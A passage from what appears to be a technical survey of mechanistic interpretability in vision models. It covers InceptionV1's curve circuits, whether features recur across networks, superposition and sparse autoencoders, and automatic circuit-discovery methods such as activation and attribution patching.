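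Olah states the result in one line and gives no error rates for left-facing and right-facing animals. A full test would compare the two groups and also remove the left-facing detector to see whether the errors shift to left-facing animals. It would also help to know how often removing an unrelated neuron causes similar errors. The result supports the claim that the neuron is necessary for recognising many right-facing animals, but it doesn't confirm the rest of the circuit, such as the mutual inhibition. One could test the inhibition by setting only the inhibitory weights to zero and checking whether images with conflicting evidence produce stronger responses.

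### How much of InceptionV1 was explained

Olah estimated in the same slides that the researchers understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", including about 80% of early vision. If early vision means the 1,056 neurons of the first five layers, they would have understood about 845 of those and about 2,155 neurons in the later layers, or about 24% of the later layers' neurons.

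These figures measure how many neurons the researchers could describe, and Olah treats understanding the weights as a separate step. Far fewer neurons had their weights explained in as much detail as those of the curve detectors. The curve circuit has 50,000 parameters, fewer than the 84,992 trained weights that lead from mixed3a into a single branch of mixed3b. Olah wrote that no one understood any non-trivial neural network, and proposed fully understanding InceptionV1 as a challenge for the field. *Zoom In* says that the researchers had "only scratched the surface" of one vision model.

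Progress was also slow. The researchers expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months. *Curve Detectors* argues that this is less worrying than it sounds, because they understood the basics at first glance and chose to keep going. A first glance may be enough to see what the neurons do, but writing a copy by hand or making an edit with predictable effects requires the slower work.

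Later research also raises the question of whether the ten neurons are the right units for this circuit. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found additional directions that respond to curves at angles that have no dedicated neuron. In *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), Fel, Jacobs and colleagues conclude that the known detectors all read from one continuous curve manifold, a set of activation patterns that changes smoothly as the curve does. On this view, the ten neurons are samples from a continuous range of angles, and a circuit diagram with ten separate detectors divides up a single representation.

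## Whether the same features and circuits recur across networks

The accounts of the curve and dog head circuits describe one trained network. Olah and colleagues also described what would be needed to show that other networks contain the same features and circuits.

Researchers would first have to characterise a feature carefully in several networks to make sure it is the same feature and not a correlated one. Olah and colleagues give the example of a detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies. Suppose four of ten images show dogs, one shows a fur coat and five show neither. The fur detector has the value 1 on the images of dogs and the coat, and the dog detector has the value 1 only on the images of dogs. Their correlation is 0.82, although they detect different things.

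Researchers would then have to find matching features in several layers of each network and show that the weights connecting them have the same structure. Matching features don't guarantee matching weights, because networks can compute the same feature in different ways. For example, another network's high-low frequency detectors might respond almost identically to InceptionV1's but combine earlier neurons that already have a preferred angle.

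### The evidence from 2020 and 2021

Olah and colleagues described their evidence that features recur across networks as anecdotal. They found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, four image classifiers with quite different designs. They also saw a couple of low-level features in networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes, and in plain convolutional networks trained from scratch on ImageNet. They did not know whether such features were typical or exceptional. Early features are probably the easiest case, since researchers already agreed that the first layer of a vision network learns Gabor filters.

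*High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports single neurons of this kind in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, and each network's neurons together cover the full circle of angles. In these networks and in InceptionV1, the neurons sit between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. In a copy of AlexNet trained on Places, the researchers found only approximate candidates, for three directions.

### Neurons matched across models

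Finding matches by eye is slow, and it favours features that the researcher already knows. Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023), in *Rosetta Neurons*, automated the search for eight vision models. Five of the models analyse images and three generate them, and their training used class labels, captions or no labels at all. The method works as follows:

1. A generator produces 1,600 images, and the other models process them.
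2. For each pair of neurons from the generator and another model, a program computes the correlation between their values over all images and positions.
3. The program keeps a pair only if each neuron is among the other's five closest matches.
4. It then looks for neurons in the generator that have a match in every other model, and groups near-duplicates.

This typically left around 50 shared concepts, such as contours, parts of objects and colours. Generating images for a matched pair could also help separate correlated features. For example, the generated images showed that one pair responded to the colour red, though it might have seemed to detect hats.

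Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, studied how the number of matching neurons across vision models changes as the models grow. They compared models with 80 million to 5 billion parameters on 50,000 generated images, and kept only pairs of neurons that were each other's best match. The number of matches grew roughly as the number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matched ones, so the matched share falls to about 40% of what it was.

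The trend with model size must come from what the models learn, because untrained networks gave few matches and the number did not grow steadily with size. This comparison is needed because a neuron's best match can still be a poor one, and a larger model offers more candidates. Performance dropped sharply when Dravid and colleagues removed the matched neurons, so these neurons also contribute to the models' performance.

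Larger models may have a separate neuron for more of the most useful features, and mix the remaining features in ways that differ between models. To test this, Dravid and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activated each neuron most and asked whether they shared one visual feature. As the models grew, GPT-5.4 answered yes more often for matched neurons and less often for the others. But the test covers only each neuron's strongest responses.

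### Shared features that neurons do not show

If two networks store the same features in different superpositions, a search for matching neurons will miss some of what they share. Suppose a neuron in one network responds to a single feature, while its best match in the other responds equally to that feature and two unrelated ones. If the three features vary independently and by the same amount, the correlation between the two neurons is only 1/√3, or about 0.58.

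In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) first confirmed that small networks with 64 known features mix these features differently in their neurons when they start from different random weights. They then trained two copies each of ResNet50 and a vision transformer from different starting weights. For each copy, they trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activity as a few active features out of a large set. In the deep layers, these features matched better between copies than the neurons did. In a middle layer, the features matched better than the neurons in the transformer but worse in ResNet50.

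Longon and colleagues suspect that the middle layer of ResNet50 has less superposition to undo, so that the autoencoder's errors outweigh its benefit. They also concede that an autoencoder might construct new features instead of recovering ones the network uses. The two copies of each network shared a design and a training set, which makes the experiment a much easier test of recurrence than a comparison of eight different models.

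In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 162 models without analyzing individual neurons. They gave each model 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object and measured how similar each pair of photographs was in the model's second-to-last layer. They then factored each model's table of similarities into 50 non-negative dimensions and scored each dimension by how consistently it reappeared in the other models. A score near 0 means no more agreement than chance, and one near 1 means the dimension reappears in all the other models.

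The highest of the 8,100 scores was 0.54. Even repeated runs of the analysis on the same model agreed only to about 0.84, so 0.54 is a substantial but far from complete overlap. People who looked at the top images found no common theme in 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared. The most shared dimensions mainly grouped photographs by meaning, for example as animals or food. Differences in architecture, training data and model size did not explain which models shared the most.

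This finding gives some support to the idea of a common catalogue of features, including features well beyond edges and curves. But the shared dimensions were no more important than the others for reproducing a model's similarities, so a catalogue of only shared features would leave out much of what each model represents. Each dimension also summarises a whole layer, so finding the same one in two models does not identify matching neurons or weights.

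### Branch specialisation

Different networks can also group their features in the same way. AlexNet's designers split its first two layers into two separate branches so they could train it on two graphics processors. One branch learns black-and-white Gabor filters and the other learns detectors for coarse patches of colour. Voss and colleagues (2021) report in *Branch Specialization* that the same division appears when they retrain AlexNet, when they split the first layers of other architectures, and when they train on Places instead of ImageNet.

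The modules of InceptionV1 have branches too, and those with 5×5 filters are often very specialised. In mixed3a, this branch has 32 of the 256 neurons but contains all nine that distinguish black and white from colour. If each of the nine had an independent one-in-eight chance of being there, the probability of finding all nine would be (1/8)⁹, about 1 in 134 million. In mixed3b, the 5×5 branch has 96 of the 480 neurons and contains all 30 features related to curves, which is even less likely to be a coincidence.

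Filter size could be part of the reason, since large filters might suit curves, but it doesn't explain why colour features are concentrated in the 5×5 branch of one module and curve features in the same branch of the next. Voss and colleagues suggest a feedback loop during training, in which the early part of a branch learns features that its later part can use, and the later part comes to rely on them. In later layers, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) found features for animals facing left and right mainly in the 5×5 branch of mixed4b. These features feed into an animal-face feature that is mainly in the 5×5 branch of mixed4c.

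The detailed counts come only from InceptionV1. Voss and colleagues had the impression that curve branches are common in other networks, but this was again anecdotal.

To find out whether branches create this grouping or only reveal it, they examined the weights between the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, which have no branches. They ignored the signs of the weights and used singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into patterns ordered by how much of the matrix each accounts for. The largest pattern separated colour neurons from black-and-white ones, so the two groups tend to connect to different neurons in the next layer. A copy of InceptionV1 trained on Places365 gave the same result.

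The second pattern appeared to follow spatial frequency. Voss and colleagues therefore predicted that a network with four branches would divide its features by frequency as well as colour, and a small network they built to test this seemed to do so. These experiments show that a coarse wiring layout recurs, but not that individual connections do, and they cannot distinguish excitation from inhibition without the signs of the weights.

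### Whether the weights match

*Branch Specialization* argues that if two networks have the same features, the weights between those features are presumably the same too. High-low frequency detectors provide the closest thing to a direct test. Researchers factored the weights feeding into these detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, as they had in InceptionV1. In every network, the two strongest factors looked like a generic fine pattern and a generic coarse one, with nearly opposite weights at each position.

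This is evidence for a recurring circuit, because the other networks could have built their detectors differently. The evidence is limited because it covers only one family of neurons and the step from one early layer to the next, and because the researchers identified the factors in the other networks from their feature visualisations.

The larger studies cannot show whether circuits recur because they compare activations or similarities, not weights. Dravid and colleagues warn that matched neurons do not capture all shared computation, some of which may lie in circuits. The evidence that features recur is therefore systematic and covers many models, while the evidence that circuits recur is limited to a few examples from early layers.

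A stronger test would be to sort the curve detectors in successive layers of several networks by angle, then check whether each network has the same pattern of excitation and inhibition as InceptionV1. Looking for the dog head circuit would be even more informative, because a network could do the same job with a simpler circuit.

### High-low frequency detectors and the mouse

If networks learn the same features because they are useful for processing photographs, animals might have those features too. Neuroscientists already believed that animals have curve detectors. Some suggested to Olah and colleagues that high-low frequency detectors, first noticed in artificial networks, might later be found in animals as well. Olah and colleagues thought such a finding would be extremely strong evidence for universality.

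In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) recorded thousands of neurons in the first visual area of the cortex while awake mice viewed 5,100 photographs. Overnight, they trained convolutional networks to predict each neuron's responses, then used the networks to generate 20 images per neuron that differed as much as possible while keeping the predicted response to at least 85% of the maximum. The next day they showed the mice these images, and the same neurons' responses averaged 75% of the response to their single best image.

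Many neurons divided their patch of the visual field into two parts, one that had to contain a fixed pattern and one that could contain any piece of a certain texture. In about three quarters of the neurons, the texture part was tuned to finer detail than the other part. When Ding and colleagues built new images with this structure, the neurons responded at 86% of the level for the original varied images. Their response to images with texture in both parts was 31% of that level.

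Ding and colleagues also filled the outlines of birds and their backgrounds with stripes of different widths and angles. About 99% of the neurons preferred an image that contained a boundary, most often one where the width of the stripes changed. However, the researchers ran this test on the predictive networks, not on live mice.

They describe the two-part neurons as closely parallel to high-low frequency detectors, and both do prefer fine detail beside coarse detail. But the mouse neurons respond to more specific patterns. InceptionV1's detectors combine generic fine and coarse patterns, whereas replacing a mouse neuron's preferred texture with another neuron's reduced its response to 74%, and replacing its fixed pattern with random pieces of photographs reduced it to 55%. The mouse neurons also vary continuously in how much change they tolerate, and do not form a separate family like the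 fifteen detectors in mixed3a.

It is not known whether mice build this feature from separate signals for fine and coarse texture, as InceptionV1 does. Ding and colleagues examined 706 connected pairs of neurons in a mouse whose cortex other researchers had reconstructed with an electron microscope. They found that the receiving neurons generally tolerated more variation than the neurons that fed them, but left for later the question of how several inputs combine to produce the feature's two parts.

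## Neurons with several meanings and the search for better units

Neuron 55 in mixed4e responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Its feature visualisations show eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, which suggests that the neuron isn't detecting some subtle property they share. An analyst can describe each of these meanings, but the weights are harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can consider them individually.

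### A car detector spread over dog neurons

In at least one case, InceptionV1 separates two things and then mixes them again in polysemantic neurons. Its layer mixed4c contains a clean car detector, but the next layer spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. A network's failure to separate two things might therefore explain some polysemantic neurons, but not all of them.

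Olah and colleagues called this motif superposition. They think it lets the network save neurons for more important tasks, and that later layers can still recover the dog signal as long as cars and dogs don't appear together. For example, if one neuron responds to cars and poodles and another to cars and terriers, a later car detector computes ReLU(first + second − 1).

| Image | First neuron | Second neuron | Car detector |
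|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Poodle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Terrier | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Poodle and terrier | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both weights into the car detector are positive, so an analyst who had labelled the two neurons as dog detectors would conclude that dogs excite the car detector, although neither a poodle nor a terrier does so alone. The car feature is a direction, the sum of the two neurons, and can't be seen in either one alone. The last row shows a drawback of this arrangement, which is that a poodle next to a terrier also excites the car detector.

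### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a network has to pass three features through only two numbers, which can be negative. It can give each feature a direction of length 1, with 120 degrees between them:

$$w_1 = (1, 0), \quad w_2 = (-0.5, 0.87), \quad w_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$$

If the features have strengths $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, the two numbers are $h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + x_3 w_3$. A later neuron reads feature $i$ by computing ReLU($w_i \cdot h$). The dot product of a direction with itself is 1 and with either of the others is cos 120° = −0.5, so each feature lowers the readings of the other two by half its strength.

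| Features present | Readings before ReLU | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is present, the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it. When two are present, both readings fall to half, and when all three are present, the readings fall to zero. These errors matter less when features rarely coincide. If each feature is present on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide on only 0.7% of inputs. The next table gives the average squared error, summed over the three features, when each present feature has strength 1.

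| Arrangement | Each present 5% of the time | Each present 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Two features at right angles, third dropped | 0.050 | 0.50 |
| Three at 120 degrees, no ReLU | 0.079 | 1.13 |
| Three at 120 degrees, with ReLU | 0.004 | 0.56 |

Superposition pays off here only when the features are rare and a ReLU cleans up the readings.

In 2020 this was a hypothesis about trained networks. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that training can produce such arrangements. Its small networks compressed synthetic features into fewer numbers and reconstructed them as ReLU($W^T W x + b$), where the columns of $W$ are the features' directions. Without the ReLU, the networks kept only as many features as they had dimensions. With it, the result depended on how rare the features were. One experiment used five features of unequal importance and two dimensions.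 When the features were common, the network stored the two most important at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

The switch from one arrangement to another was abrupt, which Elhage and colleagues compared to a phase change in physics. They also found that small networks could compute absolute values on features in superposition, so superposition can support computation as well as storage. They knew of no earlier unambiguous demonstration of superposition in a neural network, but wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Researchers have since measured superposition in graph networks.

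### Sparse autoencoders

Olah and colleagues had hoped either to train networks without polysemantic neurons, a goal close to that of weight-sparse training, or to "unfold" an existing network so that each unit has one meaning. Researchers now mostly attempt the unfolding with a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that they train on the activations of one layer. In the basic version, which Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compare with several newer ones, an encoder turns the activations $x$ into a longer list of feature values $z$, and a decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation of $x$:

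$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b)), \quad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\, z + b$$

Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the feature values:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

A larger λ leaves fewer features active at once. The penalty is necessary because different feature values can give the same reconstruction. For example, if the decoder's columns are the three directions above, they add up to zero, so raising all three feature values by the same amount doesn't change the reconstruction. Feature values of (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) therefore both reconstruct the activation (1, 0). Their sums are 1 and 4, so the penalty favours the first, in which only the feature that is really present is active. The columns need a fixed length, or a penalty that takes their length into account, because otherwise the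 autoencoder could reduce the penalty by shrinking the feature values and lengthening the columns to match. TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest feature values.

### The missing curve detectors

Liv Gorton applied this method to the first five layers of InceptionV1 in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*. Most positions in a photograph show background and produce small activations, so she sampled ten positions per image, favouring those with large activations. In mixed3b, she trained the autoencoder on the 5×5 branch, with eight times as many features as neurons.

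Some of the resulting features matched the known curve detectors, and others detected curves at angles that have no dedicated neuron. Gorton confirmed this with the same kind of drawn curves the circuits researchers had used.

Neuron 359 shows how some of the gaps arose. The circuits researchers had classified it as a "double curve" detector because it responds to curves at two very different angles. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each curve and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder, so she trained two more autoencoders with stronger sparsity penalties. The maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell, and the maximum activations of the two single-curve features rose. This fits her suspicion but also shows that the choice of penalty affects which features appear.

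The method also helped with neurons that the original researchers had been unable to categorise, such as neuron 44 in conv2d1. The autoencoder broke this neuron down into brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast and complex Gabor filters. Gorton presented these cases as examples and did not systematically test how typical they are. Later experiments on all branches of mixed3b together showed that many features are spread over several branches. Even the feature most concentrated in the 5×5 branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there, so an autoencoder trained on one branch will miss part of what the layer represents.

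An autoencoder returns its features in no particular order, so an analyst still has to group them into families. Gorton (2024) automated this for mixed3b in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*. She trained a variant of the autoencoder to take the activations for an image and reconstruct those for 32 rotated and mirrored versions of it. Two features belong to the same family if rotating or mirroring one gives approximately the other. The resulting groups largely matched the families the circuits researchers assembled by hand. The method also recovered each feature's symmetry. For example, a line detector looks the same after half a turn, while a curve detector does so only after a full turn.

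### Circuits built from features

The definition of a circuit in *Zoom In* already allowed directions as nodes, so the new features can replace neurons. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* takes the circuit that leads from left-facing and right-facing animals to animal faces and extends it by one layer. In mixed4d, the face feature leads to a feature for dogs with fluffy white fur and two for dogs' legs. Superposition had made such late layers hard to analyse neuron by neuron, but this extension is a single qualitative example.

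In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues measured the benefit of using autoencoder features instead of neurons in three vision transformers. They built circuits from each with the same search method and tested them on 1,500 ImageNet images. Their faithfulness score, averaged over circuits of different sizes, is 0% if a circuit does no better than an empty one and 100% if it matches the full model's preference for the correct class.

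| Model | Circuits of neurons | Circuits of features |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | 61.4% | 94.1% |
| DINOv2 | 42.8% | 85.1% |
| CLIP | 32.4% | 82.3% |

In blind ratings, both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field also judged the features more interpretable than neurons in every layer. In one circuit in the supervised model, colour contrasts feed a line detector, lines feed a curve detector, and lines and curves together feed a more complex curve detector. This resembles the curve circuit of InceptionV1, which has a very different architecture, and is further evidence that circuits recur across networks.

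Kim and colleagues also used the circuits to predict the effect of an edit. The model's "freight car" class depended partly on a feature for graffiti. They removed this feature and similar misleading ones for six other classes. The model became better at distinguishing real members of a class from images that contained only the misleading cue (the score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect), and its overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points.

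### What the autoencoder leaves out or adds

Autoencoders never reconstruct a layer exactly. Kim and colleagues accepted autoencoders that left up to 15% of the variance in a layer unexplained, and represented the remainder as a separate node in the circuit, called an error node. Their circuit for detecting the left side of an object includes one of these nodes, and nobody knows what it represents, so that part of the circuit remains unexplained. Error nodes may also account for some of the gain in faithfulness, since a single one can carry everything that the features miss in a layer.

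The features also depend on the size of the dictionary, which is the number of features the autoencoder can learn. In the triangle, when the first two features occur together, the activation is $w_1 + w_2$, which also has length 1. Describing it with two features incurs a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with room for a fourth direction can describe it with one feature and a penalty of λ, so the penalty favors merging two things that the network stores separately. Autoencoders can also do the opposite. Klotz and colleagues give the example of a bird's striped belly, which an autoencoder may split into one feature for stripes and another for bellies.

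One study tested autoencoders with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features on photographs that people had annotated with properties such as the pattern on a bird's breast. It also used an image generator to make pairs of photographs that differ in one annotated property, and checked whether the matching features changed as expected. For TopK autoencoders on the bird photographs, larger dictionaries matched the annotations better up to 2,048 features, but the response to the edits peaked at a smaller size and then dropped sharply. Moderate sizes gave the best compromise between the two measures. Probes trained to find the annotated properties matched the annotations much better than any type of autoencoder did, so the activations contained much information that the autoencoders did not capture in separate features.

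Even with the size fixed, another training run gives different features. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained the same autoencoder four times on DINOv2 activations, changing only the random seed. When they matched the features of two runs as closely as possible, the average cosine similarity between matched features was around 0.5. As a first approximation, they took this to mean that half of the concepts survive a rerun, but the same average could also arise if most features changed moderately. Either way, retraining the autoencoder could make a circuit diagram look quite different, even though the network is the same.

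Fel and colleagues proposed to stabilise the features by requiring each direction to be a weighted average of real activations. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found that the training runs used to test this had all started from the same directions, so they agreed before training began. Their agreement is therefore not useful evidence for the features. With random starting points in a small language model, the constrained autoencoders differed more between runs than ordinary ones did, with an average distance of about 0.35 compared with 0.17.

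### Regions instead of directions

All these methods assume that features are directions. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) objects that directions cannot describe how a network uses its non-linear steps. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU($s$ − 1), where $s$ is the strength of a feature. Raising $s$ from 0 to 0.5 has no effect on the output, while raising it from 2 to 2.5, a change of the same size in the same direction, adds 0.5.

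The proposed alternative is to study regions of activation space. Each ReLU divides this space into the activations for which it outputs zero and those for which it doesn't. Together, the ReLUs divide it into flat-sided regions called polytopes, and the network is exactly linear within each one. The boundary detector whose expanded weights cancelled has two such regions with opposite gradients, so no single set of linear weights describes both.

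Regions are hard to interpret because there are so many of them. The 96 neurons in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b alone allow up to $2^{96}$ combinations of on and off, so an analyst would have to group regions before interpreting any. Elhage and colleagues defend directions by arguing that a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in one step only if the network stores it linearly. Both views can be right, because directions describe how a layer stores a feature and regions describe what later layers do with it.

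### Measuring interpretability in 2026

Researchers have no agreed way to tell whether a vision autoencoder has found good features. Klotz and colleagues tried several popular measures on trained autoencoders, untrained ones and random activations. A measure of whether each feature has a single meaning gave nearly the same scores for all three. On another measure, based on whether similar images stay similar, an untrained autoencoder scored higher than the trained ones.

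*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapts a test developed for language models to image features. A language model reads captions of image patches together with a feature's activations and writes an explanation of the feature. A language model then uses that explanation to predict the activations on other images, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual values. The researchers checked this score in a user study and compared it with standard measures, including reconstruction error, sparsity and how far the features' directions overlap. The standard measures did not correlate with the new score or with one another. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct a layer well from a few active features even if those features don't make sense to people. Chiaburu and colleagues favour testing explanations against known answers,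 as with the edited bird photographs.

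## Automatic circuit search in image models

Explaining the ten curve detectors by hand took months, and this kind of work requires knowing where in the network to start. To trace a circuit for cars, Olah and colleagues first found a neuron in mixed4c that detects cars, then looked at the three neurons in mixed4b with the largest weights into it, which respond to wheels, windows and car bodies. Someone who wants to know why a classifier mistakes huskies for wolves has photographs of the mistake but no neuron to start from. An automatic search can start from the photographs and find the parts of the network that matter for classifying them. Researchers first built such searches for language models and later adapted them to images.

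### Activation patching

Activation patching, the operation behind ACDC, measures how much one connection matters for one behaviour:

1. Run the network on a clean input that produces the behaviour, such as a photograph of a zebra, and record some measure of the output, L. This could be the score for "zebra".
2. Run the network on a corrupted input, such as the same scene without the zebra, and store the internal values.
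3. Run the clean input again, but give one edge the value it had on the corrupted input.
4. Record how much L changes.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, write the result as

$$\left| L(x_{clean} \mid do(E = e_{corr})) - L(x_{clean}) \right|$$

The "do" means the experimenter sets the value of edge E and lets the rest of the network respond. If the score for "zebra" falls from 8 to 3, the edge has an effect of 5. If the score stays at 8, either the output doesn't depend on this edge or another edge supplies the same information.

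Testing an edge takes one forward pass (a run of the network from input to output) for each pair of inputs. Even GPT-2 Small has on the order of 10,000 edges, according to *Beyond Patching* (2026), so testing them all on 100 pairs takes about a million passes.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. For an edge from component i to component j, the score is

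$$\text{score}(i, j) = (z_i' - z_i) \times g_j$$

Here $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are i's values on the clean and corrupted inputs. The gradient $g_j$ is how much L changes per unit of extra signal entering j, measured on the clean input. If the values are vectors, the product is a dot product. Two forward passes give the values of every component, and one backward pass gives every gradient, so 100 pairs of inputs take 200 forward and 100 backward passes, regardless of the number of edges. He and colleagues use a score of this kind for graph networks.

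Suppose j receives a signal z from i, and L = 2 × ReLU(z − 2). On the clean input z is 5, so L is 6 and the gradient is 2. If z is 3 on the corrupted input, the score is (3 − 5) × 2 = −4. Activation patching gives the same answer, since L falls from 6 to 2. The estimate fails when the gradient changes between the two inputs:

| Clean z | Corrupted z | Actual change in L | Gradient at clean z | Attribution score | Score with average gradient |
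|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | −4 | 2 | −4 | −4 |
| 5 | 0 | −6 | 2 | −10 | −6 |
| 1 | 5 | +6 | 0 | 0 | +6 |

In the last row, the ReLU outputs zero on the clean input, and a small change in z does not change that output. The gradient is therefore zero, so the edge gets a score of zero although patching it would raise L by 6.

A poor choice of L can cause this failure at every edge. ACDC's original measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the full model's predictions, is at its minimum on the clean input, so all the gradients there are zero. Syed and colleagues avoided this by using other measures, such as the difference between the scores of two answers.

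The last column of the table uses integrated gradients. Hanna and colleagues developed this variant, called EAP-IG, which averages the gradient along a straight path from the corrupted input to the clean one. Between z = 1 and z = 5, the gradient is 2 for three quarters of the way and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1.5 and the score is 4 × 1.5 = 6. The score is exact here because only one signal changes. In a real network, every signal changes along the path and the program samples only a few points on it, so the score is an estimate. Each point needs its own forward and backward pass. According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the variant makes circuits more faithful to the full model.

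Syed and colleagues tested plain attribution patching on a small language model that completes documentation for Python code. The attribution scores correlated only weakly with the effects measured by activation patching (R² = 0.27) and overestimated them by a factor of about two. But on two of three language tasks, keeping the highest-scoring edges was better than ACDC at recovering circuits that people had found by hand. They acknowledge that this test is imperfect because the circuits found by hand contain mistakes. They recommend a quick search with attribution patching, followed by ACDC on the remaining edges.

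### From example photographs to a circuit

Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, brought this kind of search to InceptionV1. The nodes of their circuits are neurons, and the edges are scores between neurons in successive layers:

$$\text{score}(m, n) = |a_m| \times \frac{\partial \lVert a_n \rVert}{\partial a_m}$$

Here $a_m$ is the earlier neuron's activation and $\lVert a_n \rVert$ is the overall size of the later neuron's response. The program averages the score over the example images. Apart from signs, this is attribution patching with zero as the corrupted value, so it needs no corrupted images. An earlier neuron with a value of 10 and a gradient of 0.1 scores 1, while one with a value of 2 and a gradient of 3 scores 6. Very active neurons that hardly affect the next layer therefore rank low. The program keeps a fixed number of neurons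 per layer. It sweeps back and forth through the layers, reselecting the neurons with the highest scores to or from those already in the circuit, until the selection stops changing.

The search used 100 photographs of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars, with five neurons per layer. It found all four neurons of the circuit that Olah and colleagues had traced, along with other neurons that respond to cars.

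Rajaram and colleagues made a dataset called CatFish to test the method where the right answer was known. Each image contains two small photographs on a plain background, and each of the 20 classes is a pair of concepts, such as a tabby cat and pyjamas. They retrained InceptionV1 on these classes and searched for a circuit for each single concept, using 25 images. They then blocked the signal between neurons in the first two layers of each circuit.

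Blocking the tabby circuit should affect only the classes that include a tabby. Accuracy on those classes did fall sharply, while accuracy on the others rose slightly. With the sports car circuit blocked, the network no longer recognised the car when shown a sports car with a loafer, but it still recognised the loafer and gave roughly equal probability to every class that includes one.

Blocking the most active neurons had a smaller effect, and blocking the neurons with the largest weights had almost none. This is another reason not to rank neurons by weight alone, though Olah and colleagues also checked what each neuron responds to.

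The same search can help repair a model. CLIP, which matches images with text, often classifies a picture by the writing in it rather than by what it depicts. Rajaram and colleagues tested it on images of red and green traffic lights overlaid with the name of the wrong colour, and it was right 3% of the time. They used 50 images to find a circuit for text, then removed it, which affected 6% of the edges in one layer. Accuracy rose to 87%, compared with 50% for guessing between the two colours.

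Nobody explained how these circuits compute their results. The example images suggest what each neuron responds to, and the scores show which neurons influence which others. But the scores leave out position, so they can't show spatial arrangements such as a car's windows belonging above its wheels, which Voss and colleagues could see in the weights.

### Several circuits for one photograph

A photograph usually contains more than its class label mentions. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, therefore look for many small circuits in the response to a single image. The nodes are again neurons (hidden dimensions in a transformer). The search starts from each neuron whose response to the image is in the top 1% of its responses to all images, and follows connections forward, layer by layer. An edge has to pass two tests:

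- Setting the earlier neuron to zero must noticeably lower the later one. If it lowers three later neurons by 6, 3 and 1, their scores are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a statistical rule sets the cutoff.
- The two neurons must respond strongly to many of the same images. If 4 of the earlier neuron's top 10 images are also in the later neuron's top 10, the score is 0.4. The cutoff is the average score.

For a photograph of a scoreboard, the search found 17 circuits in ResNet50, including ones for sky, flags and a clock. Kwon and colleagues also applied it to four other image classifiers. In a vision transformer, one circuit for a cauliflower began with round shapes such as balls and flowers, and led to turtle shells and cherry tomatoes.

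These circuits are easy to read partly because of what the tests exclude. The first test counts an increase in the later neuron as zero, so it discards inhibition and could not recover the mutual inhibition in the dog head circuit. The second test favours neurons with similar meanings, so it may miss the steps where a network combines several features into a new one. Kwon and colleagues labelled the concepts by hand from example images. A label such as "clock" describes what the neurons have in common, but not how the weights produce it.

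### Circuits that survive a change of examples

Swapping a few of the example images may change the circuit a search returns. *Certified Circuits* addresses this by running an existing search many times, each on a random selection of the images. A component enters the final circuit if more than a share τ of the runs include it, and stays out if more than τ exclude it. Otherwise, its status remains undecided. The components can be neurons or edges, depending on the underlying search. The experiments on image models used neurons.

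The method guarantees that its decisions hold after up to r insertions, deletions or substitutions in the set of examples, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

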